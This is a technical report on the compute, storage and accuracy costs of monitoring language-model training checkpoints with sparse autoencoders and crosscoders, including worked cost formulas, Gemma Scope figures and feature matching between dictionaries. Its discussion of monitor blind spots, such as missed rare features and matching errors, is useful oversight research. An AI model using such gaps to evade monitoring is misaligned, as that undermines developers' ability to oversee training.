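# The cost of monitoring a training run with sparse dictionaries

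## Sparse dictionaries, checkpoints and what amortization means here

Researchers use sparse dictionaries to study what happens inside neural networks. A sparse dictionary expresses the long list of numbers that a network computes at some internal point as a sum of a few entries from a large catalogue. Ideally, each entry stands for something a person can name, such as legal text or a closing bracket. Researchers mostly fit these dictionaries to finished models. Fitting them to checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, could show which concepts the model acquires and when, perhaps early enough to act on. This would take extra computing power, and how much is far from obvious.

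### Activations, layers and checkpoints

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of processing stages called layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The length of this vector, d, is the activation dimension. In Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters (adjustable weights), d is 1,024.

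Training adjusts a model's weights over many thousands of steps, and a checkpoint is a copy of all the weights at one step. The same sentence produces different activations at different checkpoints, and monitoring means interpreting the differences. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists 154 public checkpoints for each Pythia model: steps 0 and 1, then doublings up to 512, then every thousandth step up to 143,000. Few other models have anything similar. By the paper's count, BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, has 21 intermediate checkpoints, and Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 have no public ones. A developer can save as many checkpoints as it likes, but outsiders can use only those that are released, which is partly why the paper's experiments stop at 1.4 billion parameters.

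### The sparse autoencoder

An activation is hard to interpret one number at a time because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*). One hypothesis is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the d-dimensional space instead of its own coordinate. The directions then overlap slightly, which does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

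A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into F feature strengths, where F, the width, is usually many times d (the ratio F/d is the expansion factor e). The decoder adds the active features back together. In the version that Xu and colleagues use,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

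$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(x)$$

Here ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, the two b terms are constant offsets (some versions skip the subtraction inside the encoder), and each column of the decoder matrix is the direction of one feature, scaled to length one. Training the SAE means minimizing, on average over many activations,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} |f_i(x)|$$

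The squared term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the sum penalizes using many or strong features. λ sets how much weight the sum gets relative to the squared term.

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose d is 3 and a dictionary has five features with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0, 0, 1), (−1, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, −1). The offsets are zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. For the activation x = (3.4, 3.7, 2), the dot products with these directions are 5, 2, −3.4, −3.7 and −2, and ReLU leaves only the 5 and the 2. The decoder then computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2), which differs from x by a squared error of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. With λ = 0.01 the sparsity penalty is 0.07, so the loss is 0.32. Dropping the weaker feature would lower the penalty by 0.02 but raise the squared error by 4, so training keeps it.

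Real dictionaries are much larger and much sparser. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) fitted one with 16,896 features to a layer of GPT-2 Small, where d is 768. The expansion factor was therefore 22, and about 36 features were active per token on average. Some designs, called top-k SAEs, drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each token.

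Two cautions apply to everything that follows. First, a feature's name is a guess about what the feature responds to. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe features and then predict their activity from the descriptions. Their first five features in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 would be perfect correlation, and the feature labelled "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. Second, Xu and colleagues point out that two SAEs can learn different features even from the same model and data. Feature 4,012 in one dictionary has no particular relation to feature 4,012 in another. If a fresh dictionary at the next checkpoint looks different, the model may have changed, or the fitting procedure may have found a different set of features in a similar model.

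A crosscoder avoids the numbering problem by fitting one dictionary jointly to several checkpoints, as in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025). Each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder, but all checkpoints share one list of features. The same construction can span several layers of one model, and *fmxcoders* (2026) defines it that way.

### Following, discovery and alarm

"Monitoring a training run" can mean at least three things, and the cost depends a good deal on which one is meant. None of the studies below frames its task in these terms.

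The most modest job is to follow known features. Someone has already identified a feature of interest, perhaps one that is active on text about deceiving a reader, and wants to know how strongly and on which inputs it is active at each checkpoint. Feature 4,012 therefore has to be the same feature at every checkpoint. In principle, a narrow dictionary is enough, provided that it contains the features in question and keeps up with them as the model trains. Keeping up is the hard part. Xu and colleagues tracked the decoder directions of Pythia-410M and found that most of them drift substantially during training, often continuing to move after the meaning of the feature has settled. They also found that the meaning of a given index can shift from one token to another or to a broader concept.

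Discovering new concepts is more demanding. A concept that the model acquires halfway through training has no entry in a dictionary fitted before that point, so somebody has to fit or update a dictionary on the new activations, with enough spare width to hold new entries. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) takes the thorough approach of training a new top-k SAE at every checkpoint and layer it examines, then pairing features at consecutive checkpoints by how closely their activity correlates on a common set of samples. This reveals lineages of features that begin, persist or end. However, the study counts a feature as alive only if it is active on at least 0.5% of the samples, so it misses a concept that appears in one sample out of a thousand. That cut-off is reasonable for studying general learning dynamics, but it may exclude the features that matter to a developer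 worried about rare behaviour.

The remaining job is to raise an alarm when something has changed, without identifying what. This doesn't require named features or even a good reconstruction. One number per checkpoint is enough, if it moves when the model changes in a way that matters and otherwise stays within a known range. The reconstruction error of an old, frozen dictionary is one candidate. But the model changes constantly during training, and an alarm that responds to ordinary learning is useless. The job therefore also requires a baseline of normal change, which takes further work to establish.

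*Learning to Read Out* (2026), which compared several kinds of dictionary on Pythia-160M, comes closest to showing directly that these jobs call for different dictionaries. An SAE fitted to the final checkpoint described that checkpoint well but failed on early ones. Thirty-two separate SAEs, one per checkpoint, each described their own checkpoint, but with far more features active at a time and no shared numbering of features across checkpoints. Dictionaries that spanned all the checkpoints kept one numbering and stayed sparse, but they needed more parameters because each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder. A final-checkpoint dictionary is therefore poorly suited to following features back through training, but it could work quite well for an alarm triggered by rising error. The study fitted its dictionaries to the weights of the unembedding matrix, which converts the last activation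 into scores for the next token, so dictionaries fitted to activations may behave differently.

Even the shared numbering of features in a joint dictionary is a modelling choice. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses crosscoders to track features across successive training tasks. It describes the tracking as approximate and warns against treating crosscoder features as ground truth.

The compute needed for monitoring therefore depends on the job. Discovery should need the most, because it means fitting a new dictionary each time. Following and alarm can reuse earlier dictionaries, though these may no longer fit the model.

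### What a training run costs

To compare prices one needs a unit. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second measures the speed of hardware, which is a different quantity.) Developers and regulators usually approximate the computation in a training run as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

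The 6 is the approximate number of FLOPs per weight needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the pass takes about 2N FLOPs per token. The backward pass, which works out how the weights should change, computes one set of gradients for the weights and another for the inputs of each layer. Each set takes 2 FLOPs per weight, according to *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024). The estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) adopt it for the EU's AI Act. Their worked example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs.

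Harvesting means running text through a checkpoint to collect its activations. It needs no backward pass, so a harvested token takes at most about a third as much compute as a training token.

In this report, N always means active parameters. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which divide part of each layer into separate blocks and use only a few of them for any one token. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) puts the forward pass of such a model at 2 FLOPs per active parameter. For small models, it also matters whether N includes the embedding matrix, which stores a vector for each token in the vocabulary. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes how two influential studies of scaling made opposite choices. GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, and with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and d = 768, its embedding matrix accounts for about 39 million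 of them, or 31% (own calculation). Percentages from studies of very small models can therefore change noticeably depending on whether the embedding matrix is counted, though the effect is minor in a model with tens of billions of parameters.

The formula also leaves out the part of attention, the mechanism by which tokens draw on one another, that takes more compute as the text gets longer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* justifies the omission for models in which d is much larger than a twelfth of the text length. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the error for Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens and used very long ones in only about 5% of its training. The simple formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs and a detailed count gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6%. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30%.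 6ND is accurate enough to determine whether monitoring takes a thousandth of a training run's compute or a tenth of it.

The same guidelines exclude purely diagnostic computation, such as model evaluations, from a model's training compute. They don't mention dictionaries, but monitoring that doesn't affect training seems to fall under the exclusion. This would be harder to argue if the developer fed the results back into training.

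### Fixed cost, marginal cost and two meanings of amortization

Some monitoring costs arise once and others recur with every checkpoint. The fixed cost includes fitting the first dictionary, choosing its settings and working out what its features mean. The marginal cost is what one more checkpoint adds: harvesting its activations, updating the dictionary if the method calls for it, and making the comparison. Amortization, in the sense used here, means spreading the fixed cost over all the checkpoints that use the dictionary. With a fixed cost A, a marginal cost m and n checkpoints, the average cost per checkpoint is

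$$\frac{A}{n} + m$$

If A is 100 units and m is 4, for example, one checkpoint takes 104 units. The average falls to 8 units per checkpoint over 25 checkpoints and 5 over 100. It approaches 4 but never drops below it, so after enough reuse, only a smaller m can reduce the average much further.

This is also why amortization helps the three jobs so unequally. If each checkpoint gets its own dictionary, nearly all the cost is in m, so there is little to spread. If one frozen dictionary serves the entire run, A dominates the average cost at first, then matters less as more checkpoints share it. This arithmetic doesn't account for whether the dictionary still works at the hundredth checkpoint. By then it may no longer describe the model, which would make it useless for following features despite its very low average cost.

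The literature on SAEs uses "amortization" in a different sense. O'Neill and colleagues write of "amortised inference", and the "amortisation gap" in their title belongs to that sense. They start from sparse coding, an older method that has a dictionary but no encoder. For each activation, it searches step by step for the set of feature strengths that best balances error against sparsity. An SAE instead uses an encoder, trained once, that produces an answer in a single pass. The compute used to train the encoder is spread over the inputs it encodes, and only one checkpoint is involved.

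By the FLOP formulas that O'Neill and colleagues give, a 100-step search with their GPT-2 dictionary of 16,896 features takes about 100 times as much compute per activation as the trained encoder (own calculation). But the encoder is less accurate. They prove that an encoder consisting of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity cannot perfectly recover the true features for all inputs, even under conditions where perfect recovery is possible. On small synthetic datasets with known features, sparse coding matched the true feature strengths more than 10% better than the SAE did. It is less clear how much this matters for a real language model, because its true features are unknown. In monitoring, the encoder can therefore miss a feature or give it the wrong strength even when the feature is present in the activation and in the dictionary. Applying an encoder to a different checkpoint from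 the one it was fitted on could plausibly make these errors worse. Below, amortization always refers to spreading costs over checkpoints.

Comparing methods by compute alone would always favor not monitoring, so the comparison also needs a standard of detection quality. Detection quality covers three things: the share of real changes that the monitoring catches, how often it reports a change that isn't there, and how long it takes to detect a real one. The monitoring ratio R is the compute used for monitoring divided by the compute used for the training run. The question is how large R is for a given job and detection quality.

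## What one dictionary costs, and what a new one at every checkpoint would cost

The most direct way to monitor a training run is to fit a new dictionary at every checkpoint. Before the run starts, a developer can use a few numbers to estimate the compute needed to harvest activations and fit the dictionaries.

### Harvesting and fitting

A full forward pass takes about 2N FLOPs per token, so harvesting activations from T tokens takes about 2NT. One pass yields every layer's activations, so harvesting thirty layers takes no more compute than harvesting the last one. A monitor that uses only a middle layer's activations can stop the pass there and save about half the compute. If φ is the share of the forward pass that the monitor runs, harvesting takes 2φNT.

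*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) counts the operations for fitting a linear autoencoder, which has the two matrices of an SAE but no step that makes the features sparse. In the forward pass, the encoder and decoder each take 2dF FLOPs per activation. The backward pass needs three more multiplications of the same size: one for the gradient of the decoder weights, one to carry the error back to the feature strengths, and one for the gradient of the encoder weights. The total is 10dF per activation, or 10dFT for a dictionary fitted on T tokens. An SAE has about 2dF weights, so the rule of 6 FLOPs per weight would give 12dF, but that rule includes the gradient with respect to the input, which fitting an SAE doesn't need. The nonlinearity and the sparsity penalty add only a few operations per feature.

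Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, provides realistic sizes. For Gemma 2 9B, where d is 3,584, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, fitted many dictionaries with 131,072 features on 8 billion tokens each. Fitting one takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs (own calculation). They report that a batch of 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, Google's processors for machine learning, so the fit needs nearly two million batches and just over 24 hours. Harvesting activations from the same 8 billion tokens, which means running the language model up to its middle layer, takes about 7.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, almost twice as much as the fit. For a single dictionary, running the language model can therefore take more compute than fitting the dictionary.

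### From one dictionary to the monitoring ratio

Suppose a developer fits new dictionaries at K checkpoints, on T tokens each time. Let L be the number of layers and m the number of dictionaries per checkpoint divided by L, so that m = 1 means one dictionary for every layer. The monitoring ratio is then

$$R = \frac{K\,(2\varphi N T + 10\,dF \cdot mL \cdot T)}{6ND}$$

Two substitutions simplify it. The width F is ed, by the definition of the expansion factor. And in a standard transformer, the number of parameters is roughly

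$$N \approx 12Ld^2$$

because each layer has four d × d matrices for attention and two matrices of 4d² weights each in its other half, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). For Pythia-410M, with 24 layers and d = 1,024, this gives 302 million. Nearly all the remaining parameters are in the matrices that handle the vocabulary.

Since Ld² is about N/12, the fitting term becomes (10/12)emNT. Dividing both terms by 6ND gives

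$$R \approx \frac{KT}{D}\left(\frac{\varphi}{3} + \frac{5}{36}\,em\right)$$

This formula is an estimate made for this reference, and no source reports it. KT/D is the ratio of harvested tokens to training tokens. The bracket is the compute per harvested token, relative to the compute per training token. For example, with an expansion factor of 16 and one dictionary per layer, the bracket is 0.33 + 2.22 = 2.56. Harvesting 100 million tokens at each of 100 checkpoints in a run of 1 trillion tokens makes KT/D 1%, so R is about 2.6%. If the developer monitors only the middle layer of a 32-layer model, the bracket falls to 0.17 + 0.07 = 0.24, and R falls to about 0.24%.

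The fitting and harvesting terms are equal when em = 2.4φ. With one dictionary per layer, fitting dominates at any expansion factor in common use, so reducing the number of forward passes saves little compute. With one dictionary halfway up a 32-layer model, harvesting dominates until the expansion factor reaches about 38, so below that point a narrower dictionary saves little.

The estimate assumes that each dictionary sees each harvested token once. Every additional dictionary counts towards m, even if it differs only in sparsity or random start. The approximation for N is rough for some models. Gemma 2 9B has larger MLP blocks than the standard layout and a very large vocabulary, so 12Ld² gives 6.5 billion instead of about 9 billion, and the formula overstates the fitting term by roughly 40%.

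### When model size cancels

N does not appear in the final formula. A model with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as much compute per training token, and harvesting and fitting also take ten times as much if e, m and T stay the same. Larger models usually train on more tokens, so R falls as runs grow if 100 million tokens per checkpoint are enough at every scale.

That proviso may not hold, because a larger model may well represent more concepts, and their number could grow faster than d. If the width has to grow faster too, e rises and R rises with it. Wider dictionaries also tend to need more data. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for dictionaries with about 16,000 features and 16 billion for those with about a million. A dictionary 64 times as wide, trained on four times the tokens, takes 256 times the compute to fit. On Gemma 2 9B, the million-feature dictionaries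 have an expansion factor of 293, and fitting one per layer would raise the bracket to about 41.

Mixture-of-experts models also break the cancellation. The compute needed for the dictionary depends on d, while the compute for the run depends on active parameters, and these models needn't have 12d² active parameters per layer. With only 6d², the fitting term would double. Such a model also stores information in experts that are inactive for any given token, so it might need a wider dictionary than a dense model with the same d, though this is a guess.

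Sparse kernels, low-level routines that skip multiplications by zero, can reduce the monitor's compute. Of the five multiplications in the count above, only the encoder's forward step has to consider all F features, while the other four involve just the k active ones. If hardware could fully exploit this, the total would fall from 10dF to a little over 2dF, and the coefficient from 5/36 to about 1/36 (own calculation). Actual savings are probably smaller, since fetching scattered columns from memory is slow. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used sparse kernels for dictionaries that span several layers, which makes the FLOPs grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than with its square.

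### Gemma Scope as a test of the estimate

Gemma Scope is useful here because its developers disclosed how much compute it took. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting the versions with different sparsity levels. They cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at three sites per layer (the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer), plus a few layers of the 27B model. The announcement, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts the compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute for generating distillation labels, the outputs of a larger model from which Gemma 2 9B learned. The paper by Lieberum and colleagues instead gives over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

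The two percentages give about the same amount of compute. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which makes 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs by the 6ND formula, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²². Gemma 2 9B trained on about 8 trillion tokens, which makes 4.3 × 10²³ FLOPs by the same formula, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²² (own calculation).

The 10dFT formula can be checked against reported compute, because the paper lists the widths, layers, sites and token counts of its dictionaries. Adding up 10dFT over that list, with one dictionary per entry, gives about 1.0 × 10²² FLOPs. There are two thousand SAEs but only about 430 entries, so each entry covers between four and five sparsity levels on average, which raises the total to about 4.6 × 10²². Harvesting activations adds only about 0.1 × 10²², because all the dictionaries for a model can share them. The estimate comes to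 about 11% of the compute for the Gemma 2 9B run, roughly a quarter below the reported 15%. Trial runs, discarded settings or an uneven spread of sparsity levels could plausibly account for the gap, and an error of this size is acceptable for a formula that ignores all three.

Repeating a suite of this size at 100 checkpoints would take 100 × 15%, or 15 times the compute of the training run, which is more than any developer would use for monitoring. The successor suite, for the Gemma 3 models, is even larger. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than 1 trillion trained parameters, compared with about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) and hundreds of billions of parameters for the first suite.

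### Why a public suite is a poor guide to a monitor

A public suite has to serve researchers whose questions its makers can't foresee. Lieberum and colleagues wanted dictionaries for every layer and sublayer so that others could trace computations through the whole model. They offered several sparsity levels because there is no consensus on what makes a good dictionary. McDougall and colleagues added transcoders (which reproduce what an MLP computes instead of reconstructing an activation), crosscoders over four layers, repeats with different random seeds, and versions of everything for the chat-tuned models. The makers train all of this once, and everyone can then use it for years.

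A developer monitoring one model can settle on one width, one sparsity level and a few layers after a pilot study. For the dictionary with 131,072 features, fitted on 8 billion tokens at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, harvesting and fitting together take about 0.025% of the training compute. A new dictionary at each of 100 checkpoints would take 2.5% (own calculation), 600 times less than repeating the whole suite at each checkpoint. Each would have the same width and use the same number of tokens as most of the suite's larger 9B dictionaries.

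A monitor with one dictionary could miss a change that shows up only in the other 41 layers, or only in the attention outputs. How much this weakens detection depends on how widely a change spreads through the network, which the cost figures don't show.

### Storing, streaming or capturing the activations

FLOPs are only part of the bill, since activations take up far more space than the text that produces them. A token is a single integer. Its activation at one layer of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, and Lieberum and colleagues stored each number in 4 bytes. For 8 billion tokens at one site and layer, that makes

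$$8 \times 10^{9} \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

or 104 tebibytes, in line with the roughly 100 that they report. They put the total for all sites and layers of the 2B and 9B models at about 17 pebibytes. A monitor that kept one layer's activations from 100 checkpoints would need about 10 pebibytes. If it used 200 million tokens and 2 bytes per number, and deleted the data after each fit, it would never hold more than 1.4 terabytes (own calculation).

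Storing activations saves money when several fits use the same data. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them once more. They stored all of theirs so they could retrain dictionaries at will. Fitting one SAE on Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data requires reading more than 1 gibibyte per second from disk, and they built a system of shared servers so that several fits could use each read.

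The alternative is streaming, in which the monitor runs text through the checkpoint, feeds the activations straight to the dictionary and discards them. It still needs a buffer for shuffling, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations, but a buffer the size of one of Lieberum and colleagues' shuffling buckets, about a million activations, would fill only 14 gigabytes. They note that streaming becomes preferable when disk space is limited or when the settings are known in advance, as they are for a monitor in routine use. If a fit fails, or the developer wants to try different settings, the activations have to be harvested again. This takes more compute, but it is possible as long as the developer has kept the checkpoint.

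In principle, the developer could avoid separate harvesting. Training already runs a forward pass on every token, so the training system could copy some of the activations during that pass. This would remove the φ/3 term from the formula. It would save 13% of the monitoring compute in the example with 16-fold expansion and a dictionary for every layer, but about 70% with a single dictionary halfway up a 32-layer model.

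This estimate leaves out some practical problems. Copying uses memory and bandwidth on the machines that are training the model, and any slowdown there affects the whole run. The weights also keep changing while the monitor collects its sample. At 4 million tokens per training step, a sample of 200 million tokens spans 50 steps. That hardly matters late in training, but in the first thousand steps the sample could mix data from noticeably different versions of the model. The text also differs at each checkpoint, so a feature might become more active only because the text included more legal documents. Running a small fixed set of texts through every checkpoint would control for this and take little compute.

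### The cheap extreme

Academic studies have fitted new dictionaries at several checkpoints with a tiny fraction of Gemma Scope's compute. Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, did so at six checkpoints of a Japanese-English model with 1.8 billion parameters. They used the twelfth of its 24 layers, an expansion factor of 16 and a dataset of 165 million tokens. Each SAE took about an hour on two A100 processors, so the six needed about 12 processor-hours, not counting the search for good settings. If the model went through its 1.7-trillion-token training corpus once, the formula gives R ≈ 0.015%. As a check, comparing processor-hours gives about 0.03%, assuming training ran at 40% of the processors' peak speed (own calculations).

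The study found that features tied to one language appear before features that respond to the same meaning in both languages. It needed little data to find this because the pattern involves thousands of features. Two of the ways it reduced the work would matter more to a developer who wants warning of something rare. It used only the first 65 tokens of each Wikipedia article, so a feature that responds to something late in a long document could not appear. Its last two checkpoints are at steps 100,000 and 988,240, so it did not observe the 90% of the training run between them.

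*Features have life history. And we should care* used even less compute. It covers seven checkpoints and four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, with 28 SAEs per model. Each SAE has an expansion factor of 64 and trained on 256,000 activations (4,000 steps with a batch size of 64), though the paper elsewhere gives its standard budget as 128,000 tokens. Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so R is about 0.001% for Pythia-410M. With SAEs for all 24 layers at all 154 public checkpoints, R would be about 0.12% (own calculation).

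| Work | Checkpoints | Dictionaries | Tokens per dictionary | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | finished models only | over 2,000 | 4–16 billion | about 15% of the Gemma 2 9B run (reported) |
| Inaba and colleagues | 6 | 6 | 165 million | 0.015% (own estimate) |
| *Features have life history*, Pythia-410M | 7 | 28 | 256,000 | 0.001% (own estimate) |

The number of tokens per dictionary varies by a factor of more than 60,000 across the table, and R is proportional to it. No other choice affects R as much. Whether training new dictionaries is practical therefore depends largely on how few tokens each one needs, and the Pythia study gives some idea of the results at the low end of that range.

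The paper's dictionaries reconstruct activations poorly. On its measure, loss recovery, a score of 1 means that the model predicts as well from the reconstructed activations as from the real ones, and 0 means that it predicts no better than with the layer's average activation. At the last checkpoint, the score is 0.58 for layer 11 of Pythia-410M and 0.33 for layer 23. For layer 11 of Pythia-160M it is −0.33, so the model predicts worse from the reconstruction than from the average. Only 2,408 of the 196,608 entries (1.2%) in the four final dictionaries for Pythia-160M meet the study's threshold of being active on at least 0.5% of the samples. Some of the others may respond to rare concepts, and some may not have trained.

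The study includes a control that trains the failing layer's dictionary on a larger budget of 5,000 steps with a batch size of 256, or 1.28 million activations. The number of active features rose only from 37 to 38, and loss recovery rose to 0.01. The study concludes that the layer itself had changed and that undertraining wasn't to blame, and other measurements support this. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features at this layer fell from 612 to 39, and the largest activation value in a sample of text fell from 108 to 15, while the model's validation loss kept improving. So dictionaries trained with very little compute did detect a real reorganization that didn't show in the loss curve, although the largest activation value would have revealed it without any dictionary.

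The control doesn't show that 256,000 activations are enough to train a good dictionary on a healthy layer. It used an unusual layer, and with five times the data the reconstruction was no longer harmful but still useless. It shows even less about rare features. A feature active on one token in ten thousand would appear only about 26 times in 256,000 activations.

### Matching features between separate dictionaries

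Because separately fitted dictionaries number their features independently, someone has to work out which feature at one checkpoint corresponds to which at the next. One common method pairs the features one-to-one to maximize total similarity, usually with the Hungarian algorithm. Another common method matches each feature to its most similar counterpart, even if several features share the same one.

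Nearest-counterpart matching and one-to-one matching can give different results. Suppose that old features A and B have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to new feature X, and of 0.8 and 0.3 to new feature Y (invented numbers). Both A and B are closest to X. One-to-one matching pairs A with Y and B with X, because the total similarity is higher that way (0.8 + 0.8 rather than 0.9 + 0.3), so A is not matched with its closest counterpart. In practice, the choice may matter little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) used the nearest counterpart because it takes much less computation, and found that one-to-one matching produced almost the same set of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1.

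Matching adds almost nothing to the compute. Comparing every pair of decoder directions in two dictionaries takes 2dF² FLOPs. For the Gemma dictionary with 131,072 features, this is about three millionths of the compute needed to fit it (own calculation). A full table of similarities would occupy 64 gibibytes, which is awkward for one-to-one matching, but a nearest-counterpart search can process it in blocks.

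The errors are a much bigger problem. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compared SAEs trained from different random starting weights and counted a feature as matched if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of a feature in the other SAE. After about 200 million activations, an average of only 19.8% of features matched across 15 pairs. The share had risen with more training, so it depends partly on how long the dictionaries trained. By this strict standard, about 8,000 of a dictionary's 10,000 working features would have no match even if the model had not changed, which would make a hundred new concepts hard to find.

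Good reconstruction does not guarantee that a second fit will find the same features. In *Learning to Read Out*, which fitted its dictionaries to unembedding weights, reconstruction barely changed from one seed to another. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility", and works out when reproducibility should hold. Under its assumptions, as the dataset grows without limit, an SAE fitted on a fixed fraction of the data ends up with the same features as one fitted on all of it. The assumptions include that both fits come close to the best possible solution, and that this solution is unique apart from the order of the features. Both may fail for a quick fit at a checkpoint. The paper also shows that two features can be the best match by both encoder and decoder and still be different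 features, because the best available match may be poor.

The boundaries of features can also differ between dictionaries. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which one feature splits into several in another dictionary, or a specific feature absorbs part of a general one. A feature for legal text might then reappear as separate features for contracts and court rulings. One-to-one matching would count one of these as the surviving feature and the other as new, even though the model had learned nothing new.

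*Features have life history* uses a more lenient test. It accepts a one-to-one pair if the activity of the two features correlates at 0.5 or more over 20,000 token positions, so drifting decoder directions don't affect the result. But a feature that is active on one token in ten thousand would be active at about two of those positions, far too few for a meaningful correlation.

An unmatched feature counts as having died or been born, so fitting errors are recorded as changes in the model. Of the Pythia-160M features present at step 1,000, 43% of the quarter with the broadest activity survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the quarter with the narrowest. The study attributes this to selection by the training process. That may be part of the cause, but narrow features provide fewer examples to learn from, so a short fit could easily miss them at one checkpoint and break the sequence of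 matches. When the analysis was repeated with other random seeds, the number of long-lived features varied by at most 12%, which supports the study's broad picture but doesn't show that the same individual features survive each time.

More frequent checkpoints make a feature's lineage more likely to break. If fitting errors broke one match in ten at random, 53% of lineages would survive the six transitions between seven checkpoints, but only 0.003% would survive the 99 transitions between 100 checkpoints (own calculation). The real survival rate would be higher for robust features and lower for fragile ones. A developer can estimate a baseline mismatch rate by fitting two dictionaries with different seeds at the same checkpoint. This doubles the fitting cost at that checkpoint, and it can't identify which mismatches are false.

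Inaba and colleagues compared the proportions of different kinds of features at each checkpoint, which avoided the need to match individual features. This method suits questions about general development, but it can't follow a particular feature, and a single new concept among 32,768 features would hardly change the proportions.

Part of the mismatch comes from starting over with new random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, two SAEs that began with the same weights but saw the data in a different order shared 30.0% of their features, compared with 19.8% for two that began with different weights. Starting from the previous checkpoint's dictionary might preserve more features and shorten the fit.

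## Starting each dictionary from the previous one

A warm start initializes each checkpoint's dictionary with the weights of the previous one. In SAE-Track, Xu and colleagues fit a full dictionary at the first checkpoint and then update it at each later one, which takes about a twentieth as many tokens as a full fit. The update also preserves feature numbering, so feature 4,012 at one checkpoint is an updated version of feature 4,012 at the checkpoint before, and the features don't have to be matched afterward.

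### How SAE-Track works

For a single layer, the algorithm is short:

1. Harvest activations from the first checkpoint and fit an SAE from random weights on a large number of tokens.
2. Go to the next checkpoint on the schedule and harvest far fewer tokens.
3. Copy the previous SAE and train the copy on the new activations, with the same loss.
4. Save the result, then repeat steps 2 and 3 until the schedule ends.

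The schedule uses closely spaced checkpoints early in training and more widely spaced ones later. In the worked example for Pythia-410M, it includes the model's first 33 checkpoints, up to step 22,000, and then every fifth one from step 23,000 to step 138,000. More than half of these 57 checkpoints fall in the first 15% of the run. The paper's plots also show a dictionary for the last checkpoint, at step 143,000, which the printed schedule leaves out. In the first version of the paper, posted in December 2024, Xu and colleagues used only 28 checkpoints, with the late ones 20,000 steps apart.

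They sample less often late in training because, they argue, features change more slowly by then. This is plausible on average, but it doesn't hold for every layer. *Features have life history* found that layer 11 of Pythia-160M lost features between steps 80,000 and 120,000, where the 2024 schedule has two checkpoints and the newer one has eight.

The schedule's first checkpoint is step 0, when the model's weights are still random, so the longest and most careful fit describes a network that has learned nothing. Xu and colleagues note that even with random weights, the same token in similar contexts produces similar activations, so the first dictionary consists mostly of features for single tokens. Features for broader concepts have to develop from these or from entries that began as noise. A developer who isn't interested in the first thousand steps could start the chain of dictionaries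 later, from a model that already represents some concepts.

### The token account

In the Pythia-410M example, the first SAE takes 300 million tokens, the next four take 5 million each, and the remaining 52 take 15 million each. In millions of tokens, the total is

$$300 + 4 \times 5 + 52 \times 15 = 1{,}100$$

Fitting 57 new dictionaries on 300 million tokens each would take 17.1 billion tokens, about 15.5 times as many as SAE-Track uses (own calculation).

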